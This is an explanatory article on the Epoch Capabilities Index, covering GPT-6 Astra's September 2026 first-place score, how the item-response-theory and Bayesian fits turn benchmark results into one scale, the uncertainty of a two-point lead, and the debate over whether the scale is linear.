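# GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index: first overall and in mathematics, behind in software engineering

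## What Epoch AI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Later that month, Astra ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many tests. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162.

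Epoch also estimates capability in individual subjects, using only the tests for each subject. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics index (Math-ECI). On the software engineering index (SWE-ECI), it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The software engineering result appears to conflict with OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date".

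The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The pace of progress gives a rough sense of the gaps. Astra came out thirteen months after GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025, and scored 16 points higher. At that pace of a little over one point a month, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to less than two months of progress, without allowing for error in the estimates.

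The subject scores use the same scale as the general score, so they can be compared with it directly. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model's Math-ECI is the general ECI at which Epoch would expect that level of performance on mathematics. Astra therefore performs on mathematics like a model with a general score four points higher than its own, and on software engineering like one with a general score two points lower. Fable 5.1's software engineering score, by contrast, is three points above its general score.

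### Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that researchers founded in 2022 to study how AI is developing, mostly by collecting data. The 8 October 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), described an estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips could run, a study of falling AI prices, trade data that suggest chip smuggling through Malaysia, and a database built on 8.3 million ChatGPT messages.

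Epoch writes its own tests, runs other people's, and since autumn 2026 has also published verdicts on their quality. A batch of verdicts from October gives some idea of the tests any index has to work with. Epoch graded one of eight tests as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to decide on the other four.

Philanthropic grants have paid for most of this work, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) the largest donor. Epoch also takes commissions from AI companies, and OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which Astra did exceptionally well. Epoch's head of benchmarks, Greg Burnham, is also quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement about the end of one era and the start of another. Neither connection is much of a reason to distrust the ranking, since Lee put the result that OpenAI would not have chosen to advertise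 in the title.

### The three models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, on 9 July 2026. When Astra arrived eight weeks later, Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Astra costs two and a half times as much, at $10 and $50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 3 September. Only a limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days.

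The Chinese technology journalist 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 2 September, one day before Astra. The two companies' best public models were therefore almost the same age when Epoch compared them, which makes the comparison cleaner than most.

A score under Fable's name may include some answers that Fable did not write, because Fable refuses some requests on safety grounds and testers have to decide how to handle the refusals. When OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 on a test of medical conversations, it let another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answer the requests Fable refused. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, likewise lists its Fable 5.1 result as "max with fallback".

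### Benchmarks and their ceilings

The index uses tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare different models on the same tasks. Most benchmarks report a percentage. OpenAI published several dozen benchmark results with Astra, and five are enough to show the difficulties.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
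|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many academic fields | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 91.5% | 90.4% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at a computer's command line | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |

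All three models score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap of 2.3 percentage points between Astra and Fable 5.1 amounts to four or five questions. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Luck and the odd faulty question can decide which model ranks higher, and the ranking can even be wrong. In OpenAI's figures, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, above Fable 5.1, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the same model nine ECI points below Fable 5.1 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October.

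A benchmark also can't show which models are better if it is so hard that they all score close to zero. It is useful only while the models' scores are somewhere in the middle, and nowadays they don't stay there long. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated three benchmarks at once: FrontierMath Tier 4, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

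### Harness and effort

A percentage also depends on how the tester ran the model. A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. To click through a website or repair a program, it needs additional software, called a harness, which passes it instructions, gives it tools and keeps a memory of what it has done.

ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them, shows how much difference a harness can make. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) reported two results from the foundation that runs the benchmark: Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. This gap of 37 percentage points is far larger than those that usually separate rival models, and anyone who sees only the higher figure, which OpenAI put in its announcement, will not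 know about it. OpenAI explained in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to resemble real use more closely, and that the changes were not aimed at this benchmark in particular. That may well be so, and one can argue that a model should be tested in the conditions its maker built it for.

In programming tests, each model usually runs in its own company's coding tool. Artificial Analysis ran Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astra scored 67 on the firm's coding index and Fable 5.1 scored 70. Epoch found the same order in software engineering, but the Artificial Analysis scores compare combinations of model and tool rather than the models alone.

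Astra's scores also depend on effort, which is how much reasoning the user chooses to pay for before the model answers. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at 43 on the lowest of its five effort levels, 52 on medium, 55 on each of the next two, and 57 on the highest. The first step up adds nine points, and the other three together add five. OpenAI's own tables use the best result at any effort level, which fairly shows what Astra can do at its best but is less informative for customers who run it at a lower setting.

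### Why one number

A single score is still useful despite these complications, because the five benchmarks above don't establish which model is more capable in general. Astra is almost ten points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the mathematics problems and almost eight behind on the academic exam, and the two are nearly level on the command-line tasks. An average would not help much, because two of the fifteen cells are empty, and a missing score on a hard test would raise a model's average.

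The problem gets worse over time. Benchmarks that could tell the models of 2023 apart are now saturated, and those models would score close to zero on most benchmarks that still separate current models, so hardly any single test can measure both generations. Epoch AI built the index mainly to provide a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks and can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The index uses overlapping results to infer how hard each benchmark is, then estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks it has been tested on, provided there are at least four.

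This also gives some protection against selective reporting. Companies choose which results to publish, and they prefer favorable ones. Epoch uses these figures but adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable to the model. Epoch says this reduces the bias, though some seems likely to remain because the companies' figures are still included.

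Astra's first place on the ECI depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how it combines them. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also measures general capability, but it uses different benchmarks and combines them differently. At launch, Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on that index and scored five points below Fable 5.1. The two indexes, measured within weeks of each other, therefore gave different results for which company had the better model. Any conclusion about Astra beyond its ECI rank should also take into account its results by subject.

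In a much smaller, more practical comparison, Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, with one attempt at each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for the lead, and that no model was reliably good enough for Epoch to use the work. With so few tasks, the tie hardly counts against the two-point difference between them on the index, but it doesn't support that difference either.

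### The date of the ranking

Lee's article is one of Epoch's "data insights", short pieces built around a chart. It has no publication date, but it was online by 11 November 2026, when a web archive saved a copy. The scores narrow the date further, because they cannot be older than Astra's release on 3 September, and by about 2 October Epoch already ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 167.

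The later figures don't match Lee's comparison either. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put Astra at 169, level with Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 at 166. Both older models had risen two or three points since then. Such shifts are normal because Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. The scores of 166, 164 and 162, and the ranking based on them, therefore describe the index in September 2026, in the weeks after Astra's release and before Opus 5.5 reached the top.

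Astra no longer leads the index. By about 10 November, Epoch had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's successor to Astra as the top two models on the index.

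## 2025: how many benchmarks became one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. For example, LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three weeks later, scored 92%, leaving later models little room to improve. GPT-4 scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American competition for strong secondary-school students. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on that test and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

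No single one of these tests can measure the gap between LLaMA-65B and GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many such tests into one scale that can. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the public version of this method, and Epoch keeps updating it with new results.

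### A formula from school testing

The method has its roots in item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. If one student gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 50% on a hard one, the percentages alone don't show who is better. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, puts both on the same scale, and uses the distance between them to predict the chance of a correct answer. Ho and colleagues replaced the students with AI models and the questions with whole benchmarks. Their formula is:

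expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Each model has one capability value, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, because the bracket is then zero and exp(0) is 1. The expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0% and 100%.

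The slope sets how sharply the curve rises in the middle, and it depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others, so scores rise steeply over a short range of capability and the benchmark saturates quickly. A mix of easy and very hard tasks gives a shallower curve, which separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

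Random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch now rescales benchmark scores to allow for both.

Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are unavailable for many tests, and they wanted to cover as many tests as possible. But this choice also makes a model's score depend a little on how test makers package their questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the halves would together get twice the weight of the original without adding any new information about the models.

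### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the first and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the same benchmark, which by the formula puts it ten points above the difficulty, and so ten points above A. B also scores 27% on the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is ten points above B. Model C takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it ten points above B and twenty above A, although A and C have no test in common.

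In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so several models have to take both tests. If their scores range from 30% to 70% on one test and only from 45% to 55% on the other, the first test must have the steeper curve.

LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 can be compared in the same way, for example through GPT-4o mini, which scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o mini alone would give a poor comparison because it is near the top of one curve and near the bottom of the other, where a small error in the score means a large error in estimated capability. Each additional benchmark of intermediate difficulty makes the estimate more reliable. Epoch AI used 1,123 scores for an early version of the index, in which LLaMA-65B scored 112 and GPT-5 scored 150.

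### The original fit

For the paper, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They already required at least four benchmarks per model, because models with fewer overlap too little with the rest. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which it runs consistently, and others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models.

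They used least squares to estimate 253 numbers from these scores: a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, except for two numbers that they fixed in advance. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculates the score that the formula predicts for each pair of model and benchmark in the data. It squares the difference between each predicted score and the real one, adds up the squares, and keeps adjusting the numbers to make the total as small as possible. Squaring makes a prediction that misses by 20 percentage points count four times as much as one that misses by 10. The calculation takes a few seconds.

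The total also includes a small penalty on large values, roughly 0.1 times the average square of all the estimated numbers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full formula. Epoch describes the penalty as an aid to efficient fitting, but it also prevents infinite estimates. The curve never reaches 100%, so without a penalty the best estimate for a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would be an infinite capability.

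Even a perfect fit would not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty keeps the distances between them, and so the predictions, the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone has to choose the zero and the unit, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

In the paper, Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an older benchmark that tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch instead fixed the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals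 about 24 ECI points. The conversion is rough because the data have changed since the paper.

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian calculation that also produces margins of error, but it kept the formula and the anchors.

### What two points mean on a benchmark

Converting an ECI score back into expected results on particular tests makes it easier to picture. Epoch AI does this for WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games on which Astra did so well. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The first three rows below are Epoch's, and the last two apply the same formula to the September scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

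| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 (Fable 5.1) | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| 166 (Astra) | 83.9% | 98.7% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at distinguishing similar models in the middle of its range, but worse at the level of Astra and Fable 5.1. Their two-point ECI gap should produce a difference of 2.3 percentage points on WeirdML and only 0.7 on ARC-AGI, and a change of harness could easily hide either difference.

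A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 165 would separate the same two models by about ten percentage points. The order at the top of the index therefore depends mostly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for the best models. These benchmarks also have the least certain difficulty estimates. Ho and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all the scores on them so far are low and fall on the flat bottom of the curve.

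### What the paper tested

The formula predicts benchmark scores reasonably well, even though it uses only one number per model. It explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better on coding than predicted, which is one reason Epoch later added separate subject scores. The estimated pace of progress hardly depended on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times, the median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

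They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to well-known tests or report only their best results. They compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published a result with those estimated from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimates were higher by 0.12 units, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about one time in five, so it may well be due to chance. An advantage that all companies share would not change the ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether some companies gain more than others, which matters more when the lead is only two points.

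The best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, or about 13 ECI points. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4 units, or roughly 190 on the public scale. To interpret this figure, they related capability to the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. The 2028 forecast corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

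The line has fit later scores well so far. Extended from GPT-5, it would have put the best model at about 164 when Astra came out, and Astra scored 166. Epoch AI later measured the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A forecast made that September would have been slightly less accurate, as the paper reported, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were just arriving.

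**Algorithmic progress.** Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because companies find better training methods. To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues first looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the training method is the same and only the amount of computing differs, so differences in capability come from computing alone. On average, doubling the computing added about 0.12 units, or just under three ECI points. They then estimated that better methods alone were adding about 0.3 units a year among the leading models. Gaining that much from computing alone would take about six times as much of it, so the computing needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold each year.

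The sixfold figure is very uncertain. One LLaMA family alone gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research themselves, and a long scale might give early warning of this. Ho and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with known capabilities. When progress doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed, so they recommend treating a detection only as a reason to look more closely.

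In the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was a factor of 1.95, just below the doubling needed to trigger an alarm. In a later analysis, Epoch AI again dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the acceleration at 90%. It also pointed to METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

### The dispute over linearity

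The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed depends on a point meaning the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI assumes that it does. Its *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disagrees, arguing that general capability has no natural unit, just as musicianship and skill at football have none. One can often say which of two footballers is better, and sometimes that one gap is bigger than another, but there is no quantity of football skill to count. A scale can still have equal steps on paper, but in his view the ECI's steps result from the choice of formula.

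On the ARC-AGI S-curve, an improvement from 98.0% to 98.7% is worth two ECI points, the same as an improvement from about 45% to 55%. This equality comes from the shape of the curve rather than from the puzzles, though it may be right, since the first improvement removes a third of the remaining errors. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which the expected score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stops. On that version, the improvement near the top would be worth only about a sixteenth of the one in the middle. The two versions fit the data almost equally well: the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%.

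The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, differing only in steepness and position on the scale. There is no particular reason why a puzzle test and a programming test should share that shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, and the only requirement is that better models score higher, the results can still put models in order, but they no longer determine the size of the gaps. Lewis notes a similar problem in school testing. When researchers join tests for different ages to follow children over many years, the choice of method can decide whether the children's progress seems to speed up or slow down.

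In practice, this matters little for the overall picture. Lewis himself found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their rank order, so a chart of progress looks similar even without the sizes of the gaps between scores. He is more worried that the benchmarks have changed along with the models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the new tests. METR's time horizons would be weak confirmation of the acceleration, because METR also joined easier and harder sets of tasks, which could have had the same effect.

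He admits that this is far from proven. The newer tests may be steeper, in which case the fit accounts for this correctly and the acceleration is real. The sudden arrival of reasoning models could also plausibly have sped up progress. Still, the 90% figure looks more precise than it is.

The idea that equal steps on the index are equally impressive is harder to reconcile with a comparison between generations of GPT. When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, though many people had felt that the first step was larger. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable because few results exist for them. Both explanations are reasonable, but if impressions can be discounted, it is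 hard to see what could confirm that equal steps are equally impressive.

Epoch responds to doubts about what the numbers mean by saying that only comparisons between models are meaningful. The FAQ adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the ECI. When the index started, a gain of five points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the ECI corresponded to repeated doublings of the time horizon. Epoch's response deals with the arbitrary zero and unit, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the size of a gap is also a comparison between models and still depends on the shape of the curve.

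The dispute matters less for Astra than for the long history of AI. A different curve would stretch or shrink Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, but could reverse their order only if the two models had results on different benchmarks or did better on different ones. The estimate that the lead amounts to less than two months of progress is also fairly safe, because it compares two points with the 16 points just below them. A claim that AI advanced twice as fast in 2025 as in 2023 depends on the steps being equal over a much longer stretch of the scale, and the evidence for that is weaker.

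## Early to mid 2026: the record before Astra and its margins of error

After GPT-5, seven more models set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before September 2026. The table shows their scores in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September, two days before Astra came out. The last column gives the 90% interval, the range that Epoch calculates has a 90% chance of containing the model's score. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixed its score at 150.

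| Record-holder | Company | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | none |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
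| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The median step from one record to the next was two points, the same as Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Of these models, Fable 5 led the longest, at twelve weeks, while Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days. The lead changed less often in the early years of the index's data. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, as Mantell and Stewart noted in July 2026, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

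Fable 5 kept the record through the summer, though two later models came close. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 two weeks later. Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, which was eleven weeks older. But OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power per answer, and Epoch counts them as separate models. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, three points below its Pro version and 2.4 below Sol. The choice of version can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

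### What goes into a score

The research paper behind the index used 38 benchmarks and 179 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses results reported by the models' developers for the remaining 14.

Epoch looks for a varied set of benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Their scores must also fit on a scale from 0% to 100%. This rules out WebDev Arena, for example, which rates models against each other as in chess.

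Some of the newer tests are very long. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, so the benchmark could still separate strong models well. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Mantell and Stewart reported little sign that they do.

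Several results that OpenAI advertised with Astra have no direct effect on its ECI. The index's current list of benchmarks includes GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam, but not BrowseComp or ARC-AGI-3, and it has Terminal-Bench 2.0 rather than 4.0. The dispute over whether Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score should be 62.7% or 99.9% therefore doesn't affect the index.

Before the fit, Epoch adjusts the scores for guessing and faulty questions. On a four-option test, 25% counts as zero, so Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond becomes 94.7%. In the old version of FrontierMath, which Epoch knows has some faulty questions, the highest achievable score counts as 100%.

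Epoch then keeps only each model's best result on each benchmark, regardless of the effort level or the company hosting the model. In an older version of the data, Epoch scored effort levels separately, and GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of 142.0. GPT-5 mini now has a single entry, at 145.9, though refits probably account for some of the difference.

Taking the best result makes sense for an index meant to show the upper end of what a model can do. But the best scores may come from different settings, so the index can describe a combination that nobody could run at once. A model tested at five settings also gets five chances of a lucky run instead of one, which probably favours the best-known models a little.

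### The Bayesian fit

Epoch changed its statistical method after it had ranked Astra first. Epoch AI's profile page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, dates the Astra ranking to 16 September 2026 and the report on the new method to 4 November. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) write that Epoch made the change because the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

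The older method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the real scores. To get intervals like those in the table, Epoch repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, and measured how much each model's score varied. The Bayesian method uses all the sets of values that could plausibly have produced the real scores and gives more weight to the more plausible ones.

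It starts from the same S-shaped formula, which gives an expected score for each model on each benchmark. Real scores scatter around that expectation, and Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. An ordinary bell curve would give some probability to impossible scores, such as 103% or −2%.

The amount of scatter differs by benchmark, and the fit estimates it from the data. It also shrinks towards the ends of the scale, according to this formula from Epoch AI:

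standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

The noise is the benchmark's standard deviation, or typical scatter, at an expected score of 50%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points there, it falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and to about 3 at 98%. A benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the models' scores, whereas least squares treated a miss of 10 percentage points the same on every benchmark.

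The calculation starts from assumptions, called priors, about which values are possible. Epoch treats all values of capability and difficulty within a very wide range as equally likely, and it uses no information about a model's company, release date or computing power. Being new or coming from OpenAI therefore doesn't raise Astra's score.

A computer then draws complete sets of values, normally 4,000 of them. Each draw contains a capability for every model, as well as a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Epoch rescales each draw so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep their fixed scores. A model's published ECI is its average over all the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

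Epoch also has a stricter entry rule under this method. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of a curve give little information about capability. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count.

The beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. They might, because under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22. A perfect score can't show which figure is closer to the truth. A model's other results limit the effect, but the problem could grow as models reach 100% on more tests.

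### How certain a two-point lead is

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4. On 1 September, the scores of Sol, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were within 1.5 points of each other, and each model's interval contained all four scores. The differences appeared too small to rank the four models reliably.

Overlapping intervals don't by themselves make the order of two models uncertain, because their scores share many of the same errors. If Epoch has set the difficulty of a hard benchmark too high, and Astra and Fable 5.1 were both tested on it, both scores will be too high. The error widens both intervals but hardly changes the gap between the models.

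The two anchors have a similar effect because Epoch measures every other score from them. If the estimated distance between them is slightly wrong, the error grows for models further beyond GPT-5 and shifts all their scores in the same direction. This probably helps explain why the interval was only 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, but 6.4 for Fable 5.

How confident we can be that Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 depends on how correlated the errors in their scores are. This rough estimate assumes that their September scores were each about as uncertain as Sol's, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A two-point lead would then give Astra about a 79% chance of really being ahead if the errors were independent, which is fairly weak evidence, but about a 97% chance if they had a correlation of 0.8.

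Each draw from the Bayesian fit contains a score for both models. In one draw Astra might have 164 and Fable 5.1 162, and in another 169 and 166. The share of draws in which Astra scores higher is an estimate of the probability that it is ahead. Looking at the two intervals separately ignores how the scores are paired within each draw.

Some errors affect only one model. A harness may suit one company's model better, or a single run may go unusually well. Models may also have results on different benchmarks. Epoch published Astra's score 13 days after the model's release, when it probably had fewer results for Astra than it does now. The top score on any list of noisy estimates is also less trustworthy, because good luck makes a model more likely to come first. Astra was probably ahead by the index's measure in September, but a two-point lead leaves reasonable doubt.

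The intervals also depend on the formula being correct. They account for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that a single number describes a model badly, which is a concern when the two models have different strengths.

### Scores that move after release

Each new fit can change a model's ECI, even long after the model was released. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 at its release in April 2026 and 161.7 in the September data. Sol rose from 161.1 on 1 September to 162 in the Astra ranking two weeks later. Older models' scores can also fall, as LLaMA-65B's did from 112 in an early version of the index to 109.7 in September.

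Comparing scores from different dates is therefore misleading. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points in the same set of data, but the lead appears to be 3.5 points if Fable 5's 162.5 is compared with GPT-5.5 Pro's original 159.

The scale's anchors can also explain why the leading models' scores often move together. If new results made the distance between the anchors 15% smaller than Epoch had estimated, Astra's score would rise from 166 to 168.8 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166.5. Epoch's scores by late October were close to this, at 169 and 166, although new test results for the two models could have had the same effect. Such a change widens the gaps between the leading models without changing their order.

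Refitting the index with new results should improve its estimates and correct old mistakes. But GPT-5.5 Pro's score drifted by 2.7 points in about four months, more than the lead that put Astra first, so both scores and rankings need a date.

### Two points as weeks of progress

On 1 September, Epoch published a new estimate of the pace of progress. It drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5. The line rises by 14 points a year. A similar line through ten models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

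At 14 points a year, two points equal a little over seven weeks of progress. The reasoning line had reached 165.3 on the day Astra came out, and Epoch's 90% range for the next record-holder ran from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's 166 was a new record, but almost exactly in line with the previous two years. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November was more of a surprise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, described it as above the earlier trend, which pointed to about 168. It was at the top of that trend's 90% range.

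When the index started, Epoch AI saw that METR's time horizon roughly doubled for every five points. By that relation, a model with a two-point lead could handle tasks about a third longer, such as a task of two hours and forty minutes instead of two hours.

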